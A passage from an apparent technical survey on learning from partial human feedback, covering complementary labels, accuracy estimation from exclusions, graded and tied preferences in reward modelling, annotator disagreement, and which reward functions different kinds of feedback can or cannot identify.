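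With many labels, one exclusion is weak evidence. If annotators exclude one of the K − 1 wrong labels at random, any particular wrong label stays in the candidate set with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). This probability is the ambiguity degree, and it makes the elimination bound K − 1 times as large as with full labels. The factor is 9 with ten labels and 99 with a hundred. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) lets annotators exclude several labels per example. Excluding three labels out of ten reduces the factor from 9 to 3.

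### Estimating accuracy from exclusions

We can also use exclusions to estimate how often a model is right, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose the model answers multiple-choice questions with K options and has unknown accuracy A, and for each question we have one excluded option, drawn uniformly from the wrong ones.

1. When the model is right, its answer is never the excluded option.
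2. When the model is wrong, its answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it is the excluded one with probability 1/(K − 1).
3. The share s of questions on which the model gives the excluded option is therefore (1 − A)/(K − 1) on average.
4. Rearranging gives A = 1 − (K − 1)s.

If there are four options and the model gives the excluded one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 70%. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) derives a version of this correction that works for any loss function.

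Exclusions give a less precise estimate than the same number of full labels, because the formula multiplies any sampling error in s by K − 1. Matching the precision of n full labels takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions. At 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 exclusions per full label with four options and 12.4 with ten.

### Dividing a question among specialists

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses this estimate for questions that no single expert can answer. Each option has a specialist in its field. For each question, a program picks one of these specialists at random and asks whether their option is the answer. A "yes" gives a full label, and a "no" rules out that option. Because the program chooses the specialist at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

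With four options, about a quarter of the replies are "yes", so 400 questions produce about 100 full labels and 300 exclusions. If the model's accuracy is 70%, the full labels alone estimate it with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and the exclusions alone with a standard error of 5.2. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. The combined standard error is 3.4 points, about what 178 full labels would give.

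They tested the estimators on small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano for mathematics and GPT-5 nano for the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the average standard deviation within a run. The full-label column uses 300 full labels and the exclusion column uses 300 exclusions (120 each on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions). The last column adds K − 1 exclusions for every full label.

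| Benchmark (options) | All questions | Full labels | Exclusions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10) | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (4) | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (4) | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH (5) | 44.2 | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |

Exclusions alone gave roughly the right answer but with a wide margin of error, as the theory predicts. They do worst when there are many options and the model is usually wrong. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the model was right about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, matching one full label takes about 71 exclusions. Yin and colleagues used 15, and the standard deviation was 16.5 points, compared with 7.1 for the full labels.

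Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to improve AI systems. ADAS and AFlow are programs that search for good workflows, which are sequences of steps and prompts for a language model. They try many candidates and build on those that score well. With scores based on exclusions, both found workflows that beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and the classification of medical abstracts. But for each benchmark, Yin and colleagues tried both the raw score (how often the model avoids the excluded option) and the corrected accuracy, and reported whichever worked better. ADAS reached 47.2% on GPQA with the raw score and 42.4% with the corrected one, and 61.6% and 67.8% on medical abstracts. They attribute the differences to the larger variance of the corrected score. But the correction only rescales the score, so it can't change which of two workflows ranks higher on the same data. The differences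 must come from how the search uses the sizes of the scores, or from chance.

No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the known answers, so the results support the formula but don't show that a cardiologist's "no" is reliable. The method also needs a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form, for example by asking each engineering team whether a bug comes from its own component.

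### Exclusions that are not random

The accuracy estimate fails if people choose for themselves which option to exclude. For example, a model might answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and always pick the most tempting wrong option on the rest. The formula assumes that annotators exclude this option a third of the time.

| How often annotators exclude the tempting option | Share s | Estimated accuracy |
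|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 91% |
| 33% | 10% | 70% |
| 60% | 18% | 46% |

The model looks better than it is when annotators exclude whatever is most obviously wrong, and worse than it is when they are asked for the most plausible wrong option.

Mistaken exclusions also distort the estimate. If 4% of exclusions rule out the right answer, the estimate for this model falls from 70% to 63%. With ten options it falls to 46%, because the formula multiplies the mistakes by 9 instead of 3.

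An error rate of 4% is realistic. In *CLImage*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to pick any wrong label from four random ones for an image. The workers mistakenly picked the true label 2.8% to 5.2% of the time, depending on the dataset. These rates are less impressive than they look, because someone clicking at random would be wrong only 10% of the time with ten classes and 5% with twenty. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the workers made 61% fewer errors than random clicking would, whereas workers giving ordinary labels made 80% fewer.

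These errors greatly reduced the accuracy of the trained models. The best method reached 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the workers' exclusions, compared with 64% for random, error-free exclusions and 83% for full labels. Removing the mistaken exclusions closed most of the gap between 38% and 64%. The workers' choices were also uneven, as they tended to exclude "airplane" and "automobile", but this affected accuracy much less.

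Uneven exclusions can help if the engineer designs the unevenness. With random exclusions, accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, is only about 6%. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, raised it to 46%. They used a pretrained network to sort the images into groups of similar ones, gave each group a fixed list of four randomly chosen labels, and asked a vision-language model which label on the list didn't fit.

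An idealised version of the method shows why this works. Each class has its own list of four labels to exclude, and each label is on exactly four lists. "Not a truck" then narrows a hundred classes down to the four whose lists include "truck", whereas a random exclusion would leave 99. The narrowing comes from how the engineer assigned the lists, and the annotator's judgement adds little. In the practical version, much of the information therefore comes from the network that grouped the images. The learner also has to know how often each class receives each exclusion, which engineers typically estimate from a few correctly labelled images per class.

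### Yes-or-no questions about several labels

Asking whether one particular label out of ten is correct usually gets the answer "no", which reveals little. If all ten labels are equally likely, the answer provides 0.47 bits on average, while asking whether the true label is among five of them provides a full bit. An annotator who names a random wrong label provides only 0.15 bits.

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, study questions of this kind. For each example, a program draws a random set of m labels and asks whether the true label is in it. "Yes" makes the set a candidate set, and "no" excludes all m labels. They prove that the model's average loss on the true labels equals

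m × (average loss over the set when the answer is yes) − (m − 1) × (average loss over the set when the answer is no)

After a "yes", the total loss over the set is the loss on the true label plus the losses on m − 1 random wrong labels. After a "no", every label in the set is a random wrong one, so we can use these cases to estimate how much to subtract. When m is 1, there is nothing to subtract and the formula doesn't use the "no" replies, so it would leave out most of the replies from Yin and colleagues' specialists.

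The subtraction lets a flexible network push the estimated loss below zero, as inverting a known matrix does. Su and colleagues' best remedy was to minimise the absolute value of the estimate. This raised accuracy from 40% to 89% on photographs of house numbers, with seven of the ten labels in each question and one of the loss functions they tried.

Converting the answers into ordinary candidate sets and using PRODEN, the progressive method from partial-label learning, worked about as well as the new method. On CIFAR-10 with three labels per question, PRODEN reached 68.6% and the new method 68.9%, and on images of clothing PRODEN did better throughout. In these experiments, a program answered every question correctly. A cardiologist could answer about a set of heart conditions but not about a random mixture of heart and skin conditions, so engineers would have to choose sets that match what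 people know.

### Ties and grades as intervals

People comparing two answers also have to say more than they know if they can't declare a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses an older extension of the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person perceives the reward difference with some noise and calls the answers equal if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold t. Suppose the true difference is 1 and t is 1.1. About 42% of people then see a tie. If they have to choose and do so at random, 68% of all votes go to the better answer, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives a difference of 0.77 instead of 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that forced choices always shrink the estimated difference. The harm is worse if the learner treats each vote as a hard constraint, since half the random choices produce a false inequality.

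If feedback is read as a constraint, a tie means that the reward difference is between −t and t. Suppose the person in the running example called C and D about equal, as they do whenever the difference is at most 0.02. Then 0.5 − 0.7w is between −0.02 and 0.02, so w is between 0.686 and 0.743. A learner that took the tie to mean exact equality would conclude that w is 0.714 and rule out a person whose weight is 0.7.

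Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" are intervals too, and they can help even if the learner doesn't know where the intervals begin and end. If the person had said that A is much better than B and D only slightly better than C, the first difference must be larger than the second:

w − 0.6 > 0.5 − 0.7w

This puts w above 0.647, whereas the plain comparisons only put it above 0.6. But the learner has to assume that the person uses the grades consistently across pairs.

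Engineers often throw this information away. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team behind Meta's Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues instead turn each grade into an exact target. They would tell annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer, then train the model to predict 75%. A tie becomes 50%. Their theory assumes only that annotators' grades average out to the true share of the population that prefers the answer.

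To test this, they used a large reward model to generate votes with different numbers of grades, and trained two small models on them. The table gives accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| With ties | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five grades | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

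Most of the gain came from allowing ties. Another experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. Shares of up to 75% made little consistent difference to accuracy on RewardBench, but accuracy fell below 50% when every pair was a tie, since a model can satisfy every tie by giving all answers the same score.

In this simulation, "slightly better" stood for 80%, and the grades were designed to average out to the true share, which real annotators' grades may not do. The 75% rule also treats the number of people who share a preference as a measure of its strength. If one answer is a copy of another with a typo corrected, nearly everyone will prefer it, but only slightly. Under the rule, the annotator should call it "better", although the difference in reward is tiny.

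Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, treat grades as intervals and learn the boundaries from the data. If a grade covers reward differences from l to u, the model gives it the probability

σ(u − d) − σ(l − d)

where d is the learned reward difference and σ is the logistic function. The interval comes from the constraint reading, and the noise around it from the exact-target reading. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets of human comparisons with seven grades, and compared their method with simpler ones, such as requiring a fixed margin for each grade. The version with symmetric boundaries had the highest average score in seven of twelve comparisons.

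Afsharrad and colleagues' model was better at predicting the grades themselves. On held-out data it came within one grade of the annotator 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best simpler method, even after they fitted boundaries to that method's scores. Shifting every label by one grade, as a consistently generous or harsh annotator might, hardly affected the model's accuracy because the boundaries adjusted. They also report that when their model misranked two answers, the average score gap was 87% smaller than with plain Bradley–Terry. Part of that reduction may only reflect a smaller scale, since their method penalises large boundaries and Bradley–Terry has nothing to fix the scale.

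They also tried a loss closer to pure constraints. It has no probability model and penalises reward differences that fall on the wrong side of each boundary. When both methods had equally flexible boundaries, this loss did better than the probability model in all six comparisons on one dataset and worse in all six on the other.

Annotators can grade single answers as well as compare pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability distribution over ratings, and uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to restrict that distribution to part of the scale. Across four model sizes, these labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. When the average also included RewardBench, the labels lowered it slightly for three of the four sizes.

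### When annotators disagree

All the methods for candidate sets assume that one label is true and that the set exists because somebody doesn't know which. But a set of labels from several people may instead record a real difference between those people. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. One annotator prefers the response that goes straight to the recipes, another prefers the one with a friendly introduction, and neither has made a mistake.

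Annotators often disagree for reasons other than error. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. Annotators also disagree on questions that look factual. Of 100 annotators asked whether "technological advances generally come in waves" implies that advances in electronics come in waves, 82 said yes, 17 said it was undecided and one said it implied the opposite. They differed over how electronics relates to technological advances in general.

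The theory of partial labels doesn't apply here. The ambiguity degree, for instance, has no meaning if there is no single true label. Disambiguation only picks whichever preference is easiest for the model to predict. Intersecting the constraints is no better, since it forces a tie between A and B. If one person's weight is 0.5 and another's is 0.7, the only weight left is 0.6, which is neither person's weight.

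The right alternative depends on the learner's purpose. If it has to report how opinion divides, the exact-target reading is correct, because the distribution of votes is the truth it has to report. If it serves one person at a time, it should keep a separate feasible set for each. Both purposes require records of who said what, but most public datasets have only one annotator per example or merge several annotators' labels into one. Xu and colleagues therefore want datasets to include each annotator's individual labels, as HelpSteer2 now does.

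Recording each person's answers separately also helps distinguish disagreement from error. If each person's answers fit some reward function but the pooled answers fit none, people probably want different things. If one person's answers contradict each other, that person has made a mistake or changed their mind, or the reward class is too narrow. The test needs many answers per person, because almost any two or three comparisons fit some reward function.

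People who disagree about the best answer may still agree on which answers to exclude. An answer with an accuracy of 0.4 and a brevity of 0.1 is worse than A on both measures, so everyone in the running example would choose A over it, whatever their weight. We therefore can't learn anything about a person's weight from seeing them reject it.

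## Rewards that no amount of feedback can tell apart

A learner can eliminate a wrong reward function only if some piece of feedback contradicts it. Suppose one random piece contradicts a particular wrong reward function with probability p, and the pieces are independent. The probability that this function survives m pieces is then

(1 − p)^m

In the running example, suppose the person's true weight is 0.7 and the learner asks about random pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair score equally at some weight, and we can assume that these tie points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A truthful comparison rules out a wrong weight when the tie point lies between that weight and 0.7. Each comparison therefore rules out the weight 0.6 with probability p = 0.1, and the chance that 50 comparisons have not ruled it out is 0.5%. For the weight 0.69, p is 0.01, so the chance that it has not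 been ruled out is 61% after 50 comparisons and 0.7% after 500.

Suppose the learner only asks the person to compare A with B or C with D. A and B tie at a weight of 0.6, and C and D tie at 0.714, so every weight in between has p = 0 and no number of answers will rule it out.

In a finite reward class R, let p_min be the smallest nonzero exclusion probability p. After (ln|R| + ln(1/δ))/p_min pieces of feedback, with probability at least 1 − δ, only reward functions with p = 0 remain. For a thousand functions, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 991 pieces are enough. More feedback of the same kind can't exclude any of the remaining functions, so what it can teach in the long run depends on which reward functions have p = 0.

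### How far the analogy with candidate sets goes

This is the elimination argument from partial-label learning, and the match is exact when a person comparing two answers may also reply "don't know". That reply is a candidate set with both labels, "A is better" and "B is better". The ambiguity degree γ is then the highest probability of a "don't know" on any pair, and a reward function that misranks a share ε of pairs has a p of at least (1 − γ)ε. If the person always gives a definite answer, γ is zero and p equals ε.

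The analogy with partial-label learning fails for wrong reward functions that rank every outcome correctly. A classifier only has to produce labels, so one that labels every input correctly is as good as the true one. But a reward function can rank every outcome correctly and still lead to the wrong choice between gambles, for example if it assigns three outcomes rewards of 0, 1 and 10 when the true rewards are 0, 9 and 10. Here p is zero even though γ is also zero. More careful annotators wouldn't help, because both reward functions predict the same answer to every question.

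If people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, every answer has a nonzero probability under every reward function, so no single answer excludes any of them. The learner has to compare how often people choose each option with how often each reward function predicts they will. It can never distinguish two functions that predict the same frequencies for every question.

### Scaling and shaping

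In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out, for several kinds of feedback, what remains undetermined about the reward function even with unlimited data. They express each result as a set of transformations, which are changes to the reward function that leave the feedback unchanged.

A robot and two rooms are enough to show the main ones. At each step, the robot can stay where it is or move to the other room. Its discount factor g is 0.5, so each step of delay halves a reward's value. The table gives four possible reward functions.

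| Step | Original | Doubled | Shaped | Harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 1 | 2 | 1 | −10 |
| Move to the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Move to the hall | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Doubling is an example of positive scaling, which only changes the units. The shaped rewards come from potential shaping. One picks a number Φ for each state, here 0 for the hall and 4 for the kitchen, and adds to the reward for every step

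g × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Moving to the kitchen gains 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2, and staying there loses 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.

Going to the kitchen and staying there is worth 3 in total under both the original and the shaped reward, even though the two look like different sets of values. The original gives nothing for entering the kitchen and 3 for each step spent there, while the shaped one gives 2 for entering and then 1 per step, no more than for staying in the hall. The sum is 0 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … in the first case and 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … in the second. Shaping never changes which route is best, because the added terms cancel from each step to the next and leave only −Φ for the starting state, which is the same for every route from that state.

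The harsher reward changes only the value for staying in the hall. Going to the kitchen and staying there is still the best behaviour.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

The next table shows whether unlimited feedback can distinguish each altered reward from the original. A fragment is a short stretch of behaviour, possibly a single step.

| Feedback | Doubled | Shaped | Harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
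| Optimal demonstrations | no | no | no |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | yes | no | yes |
| Hard comparisons of fragments | no | yes | yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments | yes | yes | yes |

An optimal demonstrator behaves identically under all four rewards. In general, optimal demonstrations can't reveal any change to the reward that leaves the same actions optimal in every state.

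A noisily rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value includes all later rewards. With β = 1, the demonstrator leaves the hall 62% of the time under the original reward, 73% under the doubled one and almost always under the harsher one. Shaping lowers the values of both actions in a state by the same amount, so under the shaped reward the demonstrator still leaves the hall 62% of the time.

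Hard comparisons detect shaping. For example, someone comparing one step of staying in the kitchen with one step of moving there prefers staying under the original reward (3 against 0) but moving under the shaped one (1 against 2). Doubling the reward changes no ranking, so hard comparisons can never determine its scale. In some environments they also miss many other changes. Skalse and colleagues show that, at most, the undetectable changes are all those that keep single steps in the same order and keep a reward of zero at zero.

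Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments determine every reward except those for steps that can't happen. This requires knowing β, since doubling all rewards and halving β gives the same choice frequencies. It also requires people to compare many kinds of fragments. If they only compare complete runs that start in the hall, their choices can't reveal the shaping, because it shifts all those runs equally.

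Comparing clips of equal length also can't reveal whether 1 has been added to the reward for every step, since this raises both clips' totals by the same amount. The addition is harmless if the task never ends, but if the system can end the task early, the extra reward may lead it to keep going when it should stop.

### Noise as a source of information

The last two rows of the table show that people who make random mistakes reveal more than people who make none. In the running example, if the person never errs, a million comparisons of A and B establish only that w is above 0.6. If the person follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 10, they choose A 73.1% of the time when w = 0.7 and 62.2% of the time when w = 0.65. If the true weight is 0.7, about 175 comparisons are enough, on average, to favour it over 0.65 by odds of 100 to 1. With unlimited comparisons, the learner finds w exactly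 from this one pair.

The exact-target reading can identify more than hard constraints can, because under a known noise model the frequency of mistakes shows how strong a preference is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove an extreme case of this for demonstrations. They describe a situation with one state, two actions and any number of possible reward functions, where a perfectly rational person behaves the same way under every reward function but a noisily rational person behaves differently under each.

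Other departures from rationality can also help tell rewards apart. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, Chan and colleagues found that drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour provided only 0.004 units of information about the reward out of a possible 1.39. Drivers who planned three steps ahead provided 0.70 units, because those who cared enough about speed sometimes went off the road to overtake.

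Hard constraints can also recover the strength of preferences if people compare gambles. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 9 and 10 to a person, who can choose either the middle outcome or a gamble between the best and the worst. If they prefer the middle outcome when the gamble has an 89% chance of the best, but prefer the gamble when that chance is 91%, the middle outcome must be worth between 8.9 and 9.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that the answers to all such questions determine the reward except for scaling, shaping that is equal at all starting states, and the rewards for unreachable steps. This method requires no noise model, but it assumes that people weigh probabilities consistently.

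### Does the noise model have to be exactly right?

The extra information comes from an assumption about the noise. Skalse and colleagues note that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise don't reveal how strong a preference is. If the person's β is really 5, they choose A 62.2% of the time, and a learner that assumes β = 10 becomes wrongly certain that w is 0.65. The hard constraint that w is above 0.6 is weaker, but it still holds if the learner takes the majority answer.

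The learner doesn't always need to know the whole noise model. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) studies preferences with an unknown link function, the curve that turns a reward difference into a choice probability. He shows that if the noise depends only on the reward difference and the answers are varied enough, the choice frequencies determine the reward up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt.

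This is because reward differences add up. Suppose 70% of people prefer X to Y and 70% prefer Y to Z. If the curve always rises, equal frequencies mean equal differences, so the difference between X and Z is twice the difference between X and Y. If 80% prefer X to Z, then any other pair with an 80% majority also differs by twice the X–Y difference. With enough answers, the learner can build a complete scale of reward differences without knowing the shape of the curve.

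However, the same curve has to apply to every pair. If people judge long answers more erratically than short ones, a 70% majority no longer corresponds to the same difference in reward for every pair. The gain over hard constraints therefore still requires an assumption about noise, though a weaker one than the Bradley–Terry formula.

### When the leftover ambiguity is harmless

Several surviving reward functions do no harm if the same behaviour is best under all of them. In the running example, every weight between 0.6 and 0.714 makes D the best of the answers A, B, C and D (C ties with it at the upper end). A system that has to return one of these four can return D without finding out which weight is right.

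The ambiguity starts to matter when there is a new answer to rank. Suppose someone shortens A a little, so that its scores become (0.9, 0.3). Its reward is 0.3 + 0.6w, compared with 0.5 + 0.3w for D, so the shortened A is better if w is above 0.667 and worse if w is below. The surviving values of w now rank the two answers differently, although choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.02 of reward. Lazzati and Metelli criticise the usual yes-or-no test of whether ambiguity is harmful because it doesn't distinguish differences in ranking with trivial consequences from those with disastrous ones.

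Skalse and colleagues find that in a fixed environment, most kinds of feedback determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy. The exception is hard comparisons of fragments, which aren't enough in some environments with random outcomes because a ranking doesn't show which risks are worth taking.

Whether an ambiguity is harmless also depends on what the system does with the reward. Doubling the reward makes no difference to a system that only maximises it. But for a language model trained with the usual penalty for drifting from its starting point, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Kallus avoids this by fixing the total amount of drift instead of the penalty. Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt is harmless when a model chooses between answers to one prompt, but could mislead anyone who compares rewards across prompts.

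### New surroundings

Suppose the robot has learned the shaped reward from noisily rational demonstrations, and each reward depends on the room it is in and the action it takes. Someone then locks the kitchen door, so trying to move there leaves the robot in the hall. Under the original reward, the robot should stay put and earn 1 per step. Under the shaped reward, it earns 2 for every attempt to reach the kitchen, so it pushes against the locked door forever. Both rewards fitted the demonstrations perfectly, and the same behaviour was optimal under both while the door was open.

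Attaching rewards to results rather than actions doesn't solve the problem if results are random. Suppose that during the demonstrations the door sticks half the time, and the person doesn't care whether an attempt succeeds. A reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure averages zero, the same as the person's actual reward, so it explains the demonstrations equally well. After someone repairs the door, a robot with this reward earns 10 every time it enters the kitchen, so it walks back and forth between the rooms instead of staying in the kitchen.

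Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general for demonstrations. If an action's possible results have different probabilities in a new environment, then for any number, some reward function fits the old demonstrations and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on the action's result. Comparisons could settle this case, since a person can compare a successful attempt with a failed one.

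### Patience and impatience

Changing the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, can be as harmful as changing the environment. If the robot's discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the original reward makes staying in the hall best, with a return of 1.25 against 0.75 for moving to the kitchen and remaining there. The shaped reward still favours moving, by 2.25 to 1.45.

This matters for learning from people, because they don't seem to discount by a constant factor. Psychologists often model people as hyperbolic discounters, for whom a reward after t steps counts 1/(1 + kt) as much as an immediate one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step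 after that is 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 in advance. Once the person has bought the membership and is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home.

Three kinds of people would act differently here. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises as planned. A naive person buys it intending to exercise but goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never join.

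Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observations of any of these people, whose behaviour includes some random noise, leave the reward too ambiguous to find the best policy for someone who discounts differently. In nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, each reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in the person but a different optimal policy under a constant discount factor. The only exception is a factor equal to the person's discount over the first step, which is 0.5 when k = 1, and even then the ambiguity remains in some environments.

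The learner in this theorem knows exactly how the person discounts, so the failure doesn't come from a wrong model of the person. An assistant trying to help the gym member act more patiently couldn't work out from their behaviour alone what a patient version of them would do.

### Shrinking the set with several environments

The locked door causes trouble for the robot, but it also lets the learner remove the ambiguity by watching the noisily rational person in the hall after someone has locked it. That person would try the door 27% of the time under the original reward and 73% of the time under the shaped one.

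Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity about a reward. Representational ambiguity comes from multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it. In their setting, where tasks never end, neither changes behaviour in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The remaining ambiguity is experimental, and a learner that can choose any environment can remove it by observing behaviour in a small number of them.

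In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculate how much of the reward remains undetermined when demonstrators are noisily rational, using a slightly different model of noise from the one above. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving one free number per state. The robot's reward has four numbers, and two remain free, one potential for each room. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same person under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, leaves only a constant undetermined. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to any number of experts who share a reward, but also shows that the reward can remain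 unidentifiable when the environment includes outside variables that the experts don't control.

More recent work examines how to choose the environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out a wrong reward that feedback in a second environment would rule out. This happens when the second environment offers trade-offs that the first lacks. In the running example, if all the answers were equally accurate, people would choose the shorter one whether w was 0.1 or 0.9.

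The paper's algorithm first picks environments that add new constraints, then picks questions within them. In simulations with 50 layouts, the learned rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour in the ten layouts the learner never saw. The algorithm used 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the task and type of feedback. Asking the same number of questions at random gave worse results, even though it covered slightly more environments, so the choice of questions mattered more than the number of environments. But the algorithm relies on a teacher who knows the target reward and never answers wrongly, so it is a benchmark for choosing questions and not yet a way to learn from real people.

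### Shrinking the set with several kinds of feedback

The robot can learn both the scale and the shaping of its reward by combining noisily rational demonstrations, which reveal only the scale, with hard comparisons, which reveal only the shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of feedback always reduces the ambiguity if each reveals something the other doesn't. They add that the benefit is limited within one environment, because most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguity there.

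Which kind of feedback shrinks the feasible set fastest depends on how much feedback there is. In one small grid, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* found that five demonstrations left a smaller set than five comparisons, because each demonstration shows that one route is better than many others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smaller set, because they can also rank two bad routes, which demonstrations can't do. In a task with lava, random comparisons did worse than emergency stops, because few random pairs differed in contact with lava, while the stops came just before the robot touched it.

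In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) fitted one reward to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, with a separate noise model for each. They measured the error with the EPIC distance, which ignores scaling and shaping and so counts only differences that could matter. In a grid with a cliff, the distance was 0.48 with all four types of feedback and 0.59 with the best single type. In a grid with a trap, the distances were 0.52 and 0.62, respectively. On the grids, rewards from all four types were also more robust when they made the results of actions more random.

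Part of this gain came from having more feedback. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount of feedback, a single informative type often beat a mixture on the small grids, but mixtures matched or beat the best single type on harder control tasks. All the feedback in these experiments was simulated.

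## When the assumed link between people and their feedback is false

A hard constraint depends on a model of the person, even though it looks like a cautious way to use feedback. To infer that A has the higher reward because the person preferred A to B, the learner has to assume that people judge outcomes by their total reward, see everything that matters, and don't make mistakes. If any of these assumptions is false, a single answer can permanently rule out the target reward, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model it would only make that reward less likely.

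Random mistakes are the easiest to handle, because the learner can keep reward functions that contradict a few answers in each batch. It is harder to handle a mistake that most people make in the same way. Suppose the person in the running example, whose true weight is 0.7, compares D with a new answer, H. H makes a false claim so confidently that the person puts its accuracy at 0.9, when it is really 0.5. Its brevity is 0.6. The person thinks H beats D, with scores (0.8, 0.5), on both measures and therefore prefers it. A learner that uses the true scores calculates

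r(H) − r(D) = 0.1 − 0.4w

and concludes that w is at most 0.25. The earlier comparisons put w between 0.6 and 0.714, so no weight is left.

Maximum likelihood handles one such answer better, but not many. With β = 10, the answer lowers the estimate of w from 0.68 to 0.59, just low enough to make a system choose B over A. If ten people make the same mistake about H, the estimate falls to 0. A likelihood protects the target reward against errors that cancel out, but these errors all lower the estimate.

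### Do people compare total reward?

When people judge short clips of a longer task, learners usually assume that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubted this and gave the example of two clips of a fast car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the driving falls short of the best possible driving:

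regret = value at the start − (rewards during the clip + value at the end)

The "value" is the total future reward if the car does as well as possible from that point on. With some illustrative numbers:

| | Heading for the wall | Scraping past it |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 10 | 5 |
| Rewards during the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −50 | 10 |
| Regret | 60 | 0 |

Someone who judges by regret prefers scraping the wall to ordinary driving. A learner that assumes people judge by summed rewards then adds the constraint that the scrape is at least as good as ordinary driving, which excludes the target reward. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't help, because the person hasn't made a mistake.

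To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 or 2 points, before small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Reaching the destination added 50 points, and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. The researchers taught online workers these values as dollar amounts and so knew the target reward. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

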